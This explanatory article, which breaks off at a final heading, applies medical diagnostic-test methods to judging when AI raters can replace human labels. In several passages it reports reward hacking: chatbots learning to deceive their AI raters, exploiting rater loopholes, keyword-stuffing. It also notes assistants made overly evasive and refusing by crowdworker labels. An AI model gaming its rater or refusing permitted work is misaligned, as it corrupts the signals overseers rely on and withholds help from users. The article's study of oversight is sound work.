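# When a cheap AI rater can stand in for human oversight judgments

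## What AI raters do and what medicine asks of a substitute test

Companies that build chatbots depend on human judgment to decide how their systems should behave. People compare two answers and pick the better one, grade work against a list of criteria, or check whether a reply broke a rule. In recent years developers have passed much of this work to language models. An AI rater is a language model that labels, scores or compares outputs in place of a person. Many papers call it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model. A human label is the judgment a person gives on the same item.

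Medicine has long dealt with this kind of substitution. A hospital that wants to replace a slow or expensive scan with a quick blood test needs to know what it would lose, and clinical researchers have developed exact methods for measuring that loss. With some changes, the same methods apply to deciding when an AI rater can stand in for a person.

### How human judgments steer AI systems

Human judgments have their deepest effect in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one, which produces a preference label. The developer uses tens of thousands of these labels to train a reward model, also called a preference model, which scores a reply by predicting how much people would like it. The chatbot then writes practice replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies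 more likely. Nobody reads most of these replies. The human labels affect the chatbot only through the reward model, so a quirk in the labels can become a pattern in the chatbot's replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe a case from their own company, Anthropic. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to awkward requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation.

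Evaluations use judgments to inform the developer or the public how good or dangerous a model is, not to train the model. Bloom, a testing tool from Anthropic, generates conversations meant to bring out a behaviour such as sabotage or self-preservation, and a language model scores each one out of ten for how strongly the behaviour appears. When Anthropic compared 16 models this way, it reported the share of each model's 100 conversations that scored seven or more. That share depends on which conversations the AI rater scores seven rather than six.

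The remaining use is review, where somebody decides whether a particular reply, post or action was acceptable. If it wasn't, the company blocks the reply or takes down the post. A mistake in review affects one user, whereas a mistake in training spreads into the model's behaviour. Social media companies review content on an enormous scale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026).

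### Why developers turn to AI ratings

The practice of replacing human preference labels with AI feedback got its name and much of its form from Constitutional AI. The researchers wrote 16 short principles about harm, and an assistant produced two replies to a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. Another language model was then given the conversation, both replies and one randomly chosen principle, and was asked in a multiple-choice question whether reply A or B was less harmful. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label, so the label reflected how close the call was. The method produced 182,831 AI-made comparisons for harmlessness, while the researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a preference model on both sets, then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

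Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants judged those trained on AI labels less harmful than those trained on human harm labels. The comparison somewhat favored the AI-label assistants, because Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer an open, explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels came from a period when raters had scored evasive answers well. Too much training on the AI labels also had side effects, including harsh replies and stock phrases assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

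Besides saving money, the researchers wanted oversight that could keep pace with more capable systems, rules that anyone could read, and the ability to change the goal of training without collecting new human labels each time. They also warned that more automation could obscure how decisions are made.

Price is now the plainest reason to use AI raters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, already about a tenfold gap. Human prices depend heavily on who is judging. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers gave 3,069 judgments on AI-written work, worth an estimated $48,500 at professional rates, or nearly $16 each. For *Do We Still Need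 Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid crowdworkers about eight cents per TikTok comment to check for hostility to immigrants. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the same job for a tenth of a cent per comment.

A gap like that affects how much data people try to label. Hakimi and colleagues spent $416 on human labels for 5,000 comments and $28 on AI labels for 25,974. Small classifiers trained on the larger AI-labelled set then did better than those trained on the human labels. The result held when GPT-5.2 answered the same two yes/no questions as the crowdworkers, but not when it gave a single overall verdict. The researchers still scored every classifier against 1,200 comments that several people had labelled.

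A language model may be faster or slower than a person at labeling a single example. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared humans and language models at deciding whether the word "they" is singular or plural. People needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or about a minute each, while a language model can take anywhere from seconds to minutes. The model's advantage is that it runs around the clock. The crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers had to discard some workers' answers. The price a provider charges per model label may be well below the cost of running the model.

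Researchers often set up an AI rater by giving it the instructions that people already use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, gave language models nearly the same guideline as its human annotators, followed by up to eight labelled examples. Researchers then usually check the AI rater on a validation set, a modest number of items that people have also labelled, before using it on the rest. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 items by hand, adjusted the AI rater's instructions until its ratings matched theirs more closely, and labelled another 108 as a fresh check. Claude Opus 5 agreed with them best but cost too much to run on everything, so they chose the cheaper Kimi. This leaves the question of how much 648 hand-labelled items can reveal about the ratings on all the others, and medical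 researchers have had to settle the same kind of question for their own tests.

### Replacement, triage and add-on

A new test can perform well on its own and still be worse than the one it replaces. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* uses aspirin as an analogy. If half of headache patients feel better after taking it, a doctor still needs to know how many would have felt better without it. Similarly, an AI rater that is right 90% of the time is better than staff who are right 80% of the time, but worse than staff who are right 95% of the time.

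Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) complained in *Comparative accuracy* that most studies of medical tests skipped this comparison. They proposed that researchers first decide the new test's role relative to the existing one, because that role determines what evidence is needed. They described three roles: replacement, triage and add-on.

A replacement test takes over completely from the existing one. Magnetic resonance imaging replaced myelography, an older X-ray technique, for finding spinal cord injuries because it gave detailed pictures without the radiation. To justify a replacement, researchers must compare both tests' results with the true diagnosis, preferably in the same patients. A cheaper design checks the diagnosis only in patients who tested positive on at least one test. One such study compared self-collected swabs with smear tests for cervical disease. It could show which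 test found more cases and which raised more false alarms, but not what share of all cases each test caught, because it did not check the women who tested negative on both.

In triage, patients take the new test first, and only some go on to the existing one. Doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules, a short checklist, to decide who needs an X-ray. Patients who test negative don't get one. A triage test may be less accurate than the existing test, but researchers have to find out how many cases it would wrongly send home and how much work it would save. The saving can matter a lot when the existing test is scarce. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled rapid COVID-19 tests used ahead of laboratory tests, and found that with limited laboratory capacity the combination reached more people and identified more infections.

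An add-on test is used after the existing one, often for a subgroup of patients. Positron emission tomography is expensive, so a hospital may reserve it for cancer patients whose ultrasound and computed tomography scans showed no distant spread. A study of the add-on can then be small, because only patients whose result the extra scan would change are relevant.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the developer's problem

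Suppose a developer's staff mark chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable under a written policy, and the developer wants an AI rater as a replacement. The AI rater would mark every reply, and the staff would move to other work. This is the most demanding of three roles it could have. As triage, it would clear the replies that are plainly fine and pass the rest to staff. As an add-on, it would check the replies that staff had approved for unacceptable ones they missed.

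To measure any of this, the developer needs a reference standard. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. The standard may combine several methods but must not use the new test's result. For an AI rater, the condition is "this reply is unacceptable", and the reference standard might be a panel of three senior policy specialists who discuss each reply without seeing the AI rater's mark. The panel can be wrong, but for now its verdict counts as the truth.

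Say the panel judges 1,000 replies and finds 100 of them unacceptable. The AI rater marks the same 1,000, with these invented results:

| | Truly unacceptable | Truly acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater marks "unacceptable" | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| AI rater marks "acceptable" | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the rater marks positive. "Positive" means that the condition is present, so in this example a positive reply is a bad one. The AI rater marks 80 of the 100 bad replies as bad, so its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the rater marks negative, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Both figures are needed, because a rater that marked every reply bad would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. Overall accuracy does not separate the two kinds of error. This AI rater is right on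 93.5% of the replies, but a rater that approved every reply would be right on 90% without catching any bad ones.

The 80% is also an estimate, based on 100 unacceptable replies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. To narrow that range, the validation set would need more unacceptable replies, not just more replies.

If staff rate the same replies, catching 88 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flagging 27 of the 900 good ones, their sensitivity is 88% and their specificity 97%. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) say in *Targeted test evaluation* that a replacement should commonly be at least as good as the existing test on both measures, and on these figures the AI rater falls short on both. It would also make a poor triage test, since a fifth of the bad replies would never reach a person. They say a useful triage test might have a sensitivity of 99.9% and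 a specificity of just 30%, so it would miss one sick patient in a thousand and spare 30% of healthy patients a further test. The AI rater might still be worth having as an add-on if its 80 catches include many of the 12 bad replies that staff missed, but the table doesn't show whether they do.

Whether a test is good enough depends on its intended use, meaning the cases it will be used on in practice and what happens after each result. In the developer's validation set, 10% of replies were unacceptable. If only 2% of real replies are, then among a million replies the AI rater would miss 4,000 bad ones and wrongly mark 49,000 good ones as unacceptable, so three out of four of its "unacceptable" marks would be false alarms. This assumes that the rater would still catch 80% of bad replies and accept 95% of good ones in real traffic, which may not be true if the validation set had too few hard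 cases.

Korevaar and colleagues advise researchers to set the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity before the study starts, based on the harm each kind of mistake would do. They illustrate this with a study of sore throats in children, about 35 in 100 of whom have a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics. A sensitivity of 85% would mean about 30 correct prescriptions per 100 children. The researchers were willing to accept 40 prescriptions in all, which left 10 for the 65 children without the infection and so required a specificity of about 85%. None of the decision rules they tested passed, including one whose estimates met both minimums, because its confidence intervals extended below them. The developer can reason the same way, from how many bad replies it is willing to let users see in a month and how many good ones it is willing to block.

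Few public claims about AI raters come with this much detail. In November 2026 Meta said that its newer moderation systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and find 10% more real violations. Employees said that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while one language gets worse. To judge a claim like Meta's, or the developer's plan, one has to ask:

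1. What kind of error does the AI rater make: scattered slips, or the same mistake every time a certain sort of item comes up?
2. How large is the error, next to that of the people it would replace?
3. On which items did anyone measure it, and do they resemble the ones it will have to rate?
4. Against what truth did they measure it?

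## Systematic error and random error

If an AI rater is wrong on 20% of items, asking it again may fix most of its mistakes or none of them. For example, two raters might mark chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable. The inconsistent rater gets one rating in five wrong, on different replies each time. The consistent rater always gives the same reply the same mark, but it rejects every reply that mentions a drug dose, including harmless ones, which make up a fifth of the set.

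The inconsistent rater makes random errors, which vary unpredictably from one rating to the next and so average out over many independent ratings. The consistent rater makes systematic errors, also called bias, which recur in the same direction on the same kind of item, so collecting more ratings does not remove them.

Suppose a developer collects five ratings of each reply and uses the majority. The inconsistent rater's majority is wrong only when at least three of the five ratings are wrong. Exactly three wrong ratings can occur in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.2³ × 0.8², for a total of 5.1%. Four or five wrong ratings add 0.7%, so the majority is wrong on about 6% of replies. The consistent rater gives the same rating all five times, so its majority is still wrong on 20%.

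Most raters make both kinds of error. If a rater is always wrong on 10% of replies and wrong one time in nine on the rest, its single ratings are again wrong 20% of the time. Taking the majority of five ratings lowers that to 11%, but no number of ratings can lower it below 10%. Using several different models helps only if they err on different items. Padolsey warns in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, that a panel whose members share a bias will probably reproduce it and may reinforce it.

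### How much of the error is random

Exam boards have long separated systematic from random error in human markers, and Sunkavalli (2026) did the same for language models in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times, which let Sunkavalli divide the variation in scores among its sources.

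About 60% of the variation in scores came from the essays and the questions they answered, as it should. Differences in the models' overall harshness accounted for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from particular models consistently scoring particular essays unusually high or low. Only 7.8% came from a model giving the same essay different scores on different attempts, so random error made up about a fifth of the variation that the essays did not explain. Much of this random error was avoidable because it came from the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters a model's output.

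Averaging repeated scores from one model reduces its random error but not its systematic error. Sunkavalli writes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". A single score from one of the twelve models typically lay about 98 points from the average score that all twelve would give the essay. Averaging an unlimited number of scores from the same model would reduce that distance only to about 88 points.

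### Uniform shifts and errors tied to content

How much harm a systematic error does can depend heavily on whether it affects all items equally. A rater that is equally harsh or equally generous on everything produces a uniform shift. If two answers deserve 70 and 65 points and a harsh rater takes 20 points off each, they receive 50 and 45, and the better answer still scores five points higher.

Suppose that a rater adds two points for every hundred words. If the better answer deserves 70 points and has 150 words, and the worse one deserves 65 and has 450, they score 73 and 74, so the worse answer ranks higher. The error depends on each answer's length, so it does not cancel when the rater compares them.

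In the essay study, Llama 3.3 scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher than the human markers on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. On a separate set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the models differed by 15% to 33%. Yet all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores on the Brazilian essays, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so a developer who chose a rater by correlation alone would miss its harshness.

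Harshness matters when scores are compared with a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the model's average harshness and added that amount to its scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. A constant correction cannot remove errors that vary from essay to essay. Anthropic's Bloom results, which use a cut-off of seven, are open to the same problem.

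A uniform shift also cancels only when the same rater scores both sides of a comparison. Average scores for the same essays fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A school that changed versions between two year groups would see a large drop in scores even if the students wrote equally well. Sunkavalli found that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update would usually catch four of the five version changes in the study. The smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

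A model's harshness can vary with the quality of the writing. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models graded the better writers especially harshly. Another set didn't show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A developer therefore can't assume that a rater's average shift applies equally to good and bad work.

### Known biases of AI raters

The best-known errors tied to content concern length. Researchers have repeatedly found that AI raters favour longer answers, and Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a way to measure by how much. They assume that each answer has an underlying human preference score, *H*. The AI rater's underlying score is then

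*βH* + *γX*,

where *X* is a feature such as length and *β* and *γ* are constants to estimate from items that both people and the AI rater have judged. If *γ* is zero, length affects the AI rater only as much as it affects people. If *γ* is positive, the AI rater rewards length beyond that. The model can include many features at once, such as tone or formatting, and test which of them matter. It measures bias relative to people, so a liking for length that people and the AI rater share would not show up.

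A rater has position bias when the order of two answers affects which one it picks. In Padolsey's tests of eight models from the 2025 generation, the raters picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. Replacing the letters with neutral labels reduced the imbalance by four to seven percentage points. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second answer by more than five percentage points.

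Position bias is easier to deal with than length bias because the developer controls the order of the answers. Showing each pair in both orders gives both answers the same advantage. Showing each pair once, in random order, turns the systematic error into a random one. The developer can't swap or randomize length in the same way because it is part of the answer.

An AI rater's bias towards its own writing is also tied to content. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) lists it among the documented failures of AI raters. It matters most when a company uses its own model to compare that model with a competitor's. Swapping the order of the answers would not help, since the rater favours the same text in either position.

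A rater with a low error rate can still be systematically lenient. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists of ten points that each answer should contain. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Haiku was wrong on only 4.7% of verdicts, but nearly all its errors were lenient. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and overlooked 0.1% of those that were present, so the average answer scored almost half a point too high. Five of the 130 checklist points produced 25 of the 85 errors, which suggests that rewriting those five would help more than repeating all the ratings.

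The form of the question can also introduce bias. When Padolsey asked for a rating of the sexism in an item on a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 1.68. On a scale from A to E, the average for the same item was equivalent to 3.17. Each scale gives a repeatable answer, and repeating the question on either scale would not show which is closer to the truth.

### Why random error is not harmless

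Random error averages out over repeated ratings of the same item, but for yes/no labels it generally does not average out over a large number of items rated once each.

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's replies are unacceptable, and that the AI rater flips 10% of its marks at random. Among 1,000 replies, it marks 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones as bad. The apparent rate is 140 in 1,000, or 14%, nearly three times the true rate. There are 19 times as many good replies as bad ones, so wrongful rejections far outnumber wrongful approvals. Rating a million replies would produce the same 14% with a smaller margin of error.

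The noise also blurs comparisons. If another chatbot had a true rate of 10%, its apparent rate would be 18%. Its replies are unacceptable twice as often, but it would look less than a third worse. In general, if the true rate is *p* and the rater flips a share *e* of its marks, the apparent rate is

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

The measured difference between two chatbots is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so here it shrinks from five percentage points to four. Taking the majority of five independent ratings for each reply would bring the first chatbot's apparent rate down from 14% to about 5.8%. A developer who knows the rater's error rates can instead correct the total with a formula.

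### What noisy labels do to a reward model

The same formula describes how random flips affect preference labels. Let *p* be the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B, and *e* the probability that a label gets flipped. A label favours A if the person prefers A and no flip occurs, with probability *p*(1 − *e*), or if the person prefers B and a flip occurs, with probability (1 − *p*)*e*. The probability that a label favours A is therefore *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

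Here is what happens to one pair in which 80% of people prefer A and another in which 60% do:

| Share of labels flipped | Clear preference (80%) becomes | Mild preference (60%) becomes | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 10% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| 30% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 70% | 38% | 46% | 8 points, reversed |

If labels flip at random at a rate *e* below 50%, the reply that more people prefer still collects more labels, and a stronger preference still looks stronger than a weaker one, so a reward model with enough data could learn the right order. It would need more data because the flips shrink the differences between replies, which makes them harder to detect. For close calls, it needs 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels, which is about 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10% and just over six times at 30%.

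This assumes that label flips are equally likely for every kind of pair. If a rater gets 60% of labels wrong when a short correct answer competes with a long incorrect one, most labels for those pairs favor the incorrect answer, even if the rater's overall error rate is only 10%. More data would then reinforce the mistake in the reward model.

Real reward models have limited data, so they may not follow the formula exactly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on 160,800 pairs of replies with human preference labels, after swapping up to half the labels at random. Wu recorded each model's accuracy (how often it gave the preferred reply the higher score) and its reward margin (the average amount by which the preferred reply outscored the other). The margin is the signal that later training depends on.

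Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters needed 32.6%. The formula gives a halfway point of 25% for close calls, between the two. The original human labels already contained some errors, so these swaps were added to an unknown amount of existing noise. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked accuracy alone could easily miss that the signal had weakened.

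The swaps also made the reward models rely more on length, even though the swaps were unrelated to length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% of them swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. As the labels carried less information about quality, length had more influence on the scores, so random error in the labels partly became systematic error in the reward models.

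Wu then changed which labels were wrong while keeping the number constant. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the close calls, nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. This is a problem for labelling in practice, because raters are most likely to err on close calls.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, report a more reassuring result. Their labels record the strength of a preference on a seven-step scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They compared random noise with what they call "systematic shift noise". A reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test for such models. Models trained on labels with shift noise scored between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when the noise affected every label.

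The experiment did not test systematic error in the sense used here, so it is not evidence that such error is harmless. The shift moved each affected label one step up or down with equal probability, which made it a small random error. It could turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. The researchers' random noise replaced labels with arbitrary ones, which often reversed the preference. The score fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2%, close to guessing, when all were. The experiment shows that small random errors do much less damage than large ones, but not what would happen if the labels consistently favoured, say, longer replies.

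### How training exploits a rater's errors

A chatbot in training changes directly in response to the rater, thousands of times over. Medicine offers little guidance on this, because patients' blood does not change to suit a new blood test. Drug testing in sport is a closer comparison, because athletes have a reason to find out what the laboratory misses, but they adapt less directly and less often.

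In a common form of training, each reply competes with other replies to the same prompt that the same rater scored, so raising or lowering every score by the same amount has little effect. Random errors favor different features at different times, so their effects mostly cancel. But if the rater gives extra points for length, longer replies have an advantage across many prompts, and the chatbot's replies get longer. Training therefore amplifies errors that are predictable from the content of a reply.

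Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as the point at which the score keeps improving while actual quality stops improving and eventually gets worse. The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. Human judgments would have been too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used one fixed reward model as the truth instead. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, true reward first rose roughly with the square root of the system's distance from its starting behaviour, then declined. A rater that is good enough for a short period of training can therefore become harmful if training continues.

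Wu's experiment shows a milder version, without any training of the chatbot. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model picked the reply it scored highest. A second reward model, trained on clean labels, then judged that pick. When half of the first reward model's training labels had been swapped, its picks were no better than random ones. The scores it gave its picks still rose steadily as it had more replies to choose from, so anyone who watched only those scores would have seen constant progress.

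Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that ordinary agreement figures don't predict this problem well. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and trained smaller AI raters to imitate it. Some of the small raters reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The two groups differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model on a fixed set of replies than in how well they worked as sources of reward. Chatbots trained with rewards from the immediate scorers got higher and higher scores from those raters while their scores from the large model fell.

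Chatbots trained on the reasoning raters also did well with the large model whose ratings served as the ground truth, but largely by deception. Their replies fooled the rater without doing what the user asked. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. One small chatbot used it to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A second AI rater is therefore a weak safeguard if the same replies can fool it.

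Whether a chatbot learns to exploit a particular flaw in its rater depends on the chatbot as well as the rater. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI rater as the only source of reward. Before training, they measured how often the model produced various kinds of worthless answer and how often the rater wrongly accepted each kind. They call the product of these two rates exposure. If one kind of answer makes up 2% of replies and the rater accepts it 60% of the time, about three of the 256 replies in each training step earn an undeserved reward.

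The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the rater accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model rarely earns a reward honestly, so an undeserved one has more effect on training. A rater's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related raters, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three.

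To get these results, Lyu and colleagues first had to train the model on examples that contained the worthless answers, because it almost never wrote them by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 original replies were of these types, and without those examples, no flaw took hold within the 300 steps of a run. Larger models and longer training may behave differently. A validation set can also miss a dangerous flaw this rare, because 1,000 ordinary replies would most likely contain no example of it and the rater would pass the check.

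An AI rater's error rate can change during a chatbot's training, even if nobody changes the rater. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measures reward hacking as a decline in the accuracy of an unchanged rater's verdicts as training goes on. To notice such a decline, a developer has to keep checking the rater on the chatbot's current replies.

The effect doesn't require retraining a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that rewrote a prompt to improve its scores from an AI rater. The rater gave weight to certain keywords, so the system filled every explanation with them. Scores rose even though the explanations had gained no meaning.

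### Finding a bias behind a good agreement figure

Repeating the ratings shows how much random error a rater makes, but finding systematic error requires sorting the mistakes by type of item to see where they cluster. A study of medical privacy shows how much this sorting can change the assessment of a rater.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested whether a language model trained on patients' records would reveal their diagnoses. They prompted it to write clinical notes about real patients and had GPT-5 judge whether each note disclosed a sensitive condition, such as HIV or depression. To check GPT-5, one of the researchers labelled 300 of the notes without seeing its answers. The two agreed on 85% of the notes, and kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72.

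The researchers then examined the disagreements. GPT-5 had missed no disclosures, but the human did not accept 19 of the 51 it reported. In 15 of those 19 notes, GPT-5 had relied entirely on symptoms, with no mention of the diagnosis or of a drug for it. Only 18 of the 51 notes were of this kind, so GPT-5 was wrong about five out of six of them.

The instructions at least partly caused the errors, because they required GPT-5 to count symptoms attributed to the patient as a disclosure, even though many symptoms fit more than one condition. Asking GPT-5 again with the same instructions would probably have produced the same errors.

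The researchers then reviewed every positive label in the full study that rested on symptoms alone. They reversed 890 of 1,084 (82%), almost exactly the proportion that the 18 notes had suggested. The ground-truth data contained the same error, because GPT-5 had read the patients' real records to establish who had which condition. The researchers reversed 118 of the 186 positive labels in that data that rested only on symptoms.

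## How closely an AI rater and a human agree

GPT-5 and the researcher who checked it agreed on 85% of the medical notes, but that figure doesn't show that GPT-5 was usually wrong when it relied on symptoms alone. Every summary of agreement leaves something out. A developer should choose one based on whether the raters give scores, such as 7 out of 10, or verdicts, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

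### Why a high correlation can mislead

Medical researchers have often compared two measuring instruments by reporting the correlation between their readings. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line when one instrument's readings are plotted against the other's. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they show no linear trend. Bland and Altman (1986) argued in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* that correlation is the wrong way to decide whether one instrument can replace another.

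Their main example compared a standard peak flow meter, which measures how fast a person can breathe out, with a smaller "mini" version. Seventeen of Bland's colleagues and relatives blew into both. The correlation was high, at 0.94, but the two readings for the same person differed by as much as 80 litres per minute, when the average reading was about 450.

Two sets of scores can correlate highly without agreeing, because correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line, not whether they are equal. In *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, Altman and Bland point out that doubling every reading from one instrument leaves the correlation unchanged. If people score three answers 4, 6 and 8 and an AI rater scores them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, although the two never give an answer the same score.

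Correlation also depends on how varied the subjects are. The correlation between the two meters was 0.94 for the whole group, but only 0.88 among people who scored below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those who scored above it. The meters can't agree worse in each half than they do overall. The correlation was higher for the full group because its lung function varied more. Similarly, an AI rater whose errors stay the same size can get a high correlation on a validation set that mixes very bad answers with excellent ones, and a much lower one on the answers of a single good chatbot.

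Even a fairly strong correlation allows large errors. Bland and Altman cite a comparison of two ways to estimate how many weeks a pregnancy had lasted. The estimates had a correlation of 0.85, but when one method gave 35 weeks, the other gave anything from 34 to 39.5.

### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman proposed looking at the differences instead. The researcher subtracts one reading from the other for each subject, then calculates the mean of these differences, *d*, and their standard deviation, *s*, which measures how widely they spread. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between

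*d* − 1.96*s* and *d* + 1.96*s*.

These two values are the limits of agreement. For the peak flow meters, the mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute and the standard deviation was 38.8. Rounding 1.96 up to 2, Bland and Altman got limits of about −80 and +76. A patient's reading could therefore change by nearly 80 litres per minute only because their doctor switched meters, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable.

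They contrasted this with a pulse oximeter, a non-invasive device for measuring oxygen in the blood, which they compared with an established monitor. The limits were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, narrow enough for the new device to replace the old one. Yet only the oximeter had a detectable systematic error. It read 0.42 points lower than the monitor on average, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70, whereas the interval for the peak flow meters, −22.0 to 17.8, included zero. A test of whether two raters differ on average would therefore have rejected the oximeter and passed the peak flow meter, even though only the oximeter agreed closely enough to be a substitute.

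Whether the limits are narrow enough depends on how large a difference would change a decision, which the formula can't determine. Bland and Altman suggest that a difference of 10 litres per minute would not affect a patient's treatment but 100 probably would. They advise researchers to set the tolerance before the study. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to accept whatever limits they find.

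The limits are also estimates, each with a standard error of roughly √(3*s*²/*n*), where *n* is the number of subjects. With 17 people, the lower limit for the peak flow meters could have been anywhere from −114 to −45. Even −45 was too far from zero.

### An AI rater that scores out of ten

Suppose an AI rater and a person each score 100 chatbot answers from 0 to 10. The AI rater's scores are 0.5 points higher on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 1.2. The limits of agreement are 0.5 ± 2.35, or about −1.9 to 2.9. The developer decided beforehand that a difference of more than one point could change which answers pass, so the AI rater does not agree closely enough with the person.

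Subtracting 0.5 from all the AI rater's scores would remove the average difference but leave limits of ±2.35, which are far outside the tolerance. About 60% of its scores would then lie within one point of the human's, compared with 56% before. For the AI rater to pass, the standard deviation of the differences between its scores and the human's would have to be about 0.5. Rating more answers would not help, because a larger sample makes the limits more certain but does not bring them closer together. With 100 answers, the upper limit is already known to within about 0.4 points.

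*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, marked handwritten exams from AlGhamdi's computer graphics course at a Saudi university. AlGhamdi marked 20 of the papers without seeing the AI's marks. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.97.

Claude Code gave 0.68 marks more than AlGhamdi on average, on an exam worth 20. The limits of agreement ran from about 2.0 marks above AlGhamdi's total to 0.7 below it. A two-mark difference could decide the grade of a student near a grade boundary. The true limits were probably wider, because AlGhamdi calculated the statistics after re-examining the larger disagreements and changing seven of Claude Code's marks and eleven human ones.

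A total can also hide disagreement on individual questions. Two of the exam's questions, about refresh rates and frame rates, asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice. Claude Code tended to give credit for correct definitions even when the student had not addressed the advice, and its marks on these questions agreed poorly with AlGhamdi's. The questions were worth two marks out of 20, so they had little effect on the correlation between totals.

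### Repeatability limits agreement

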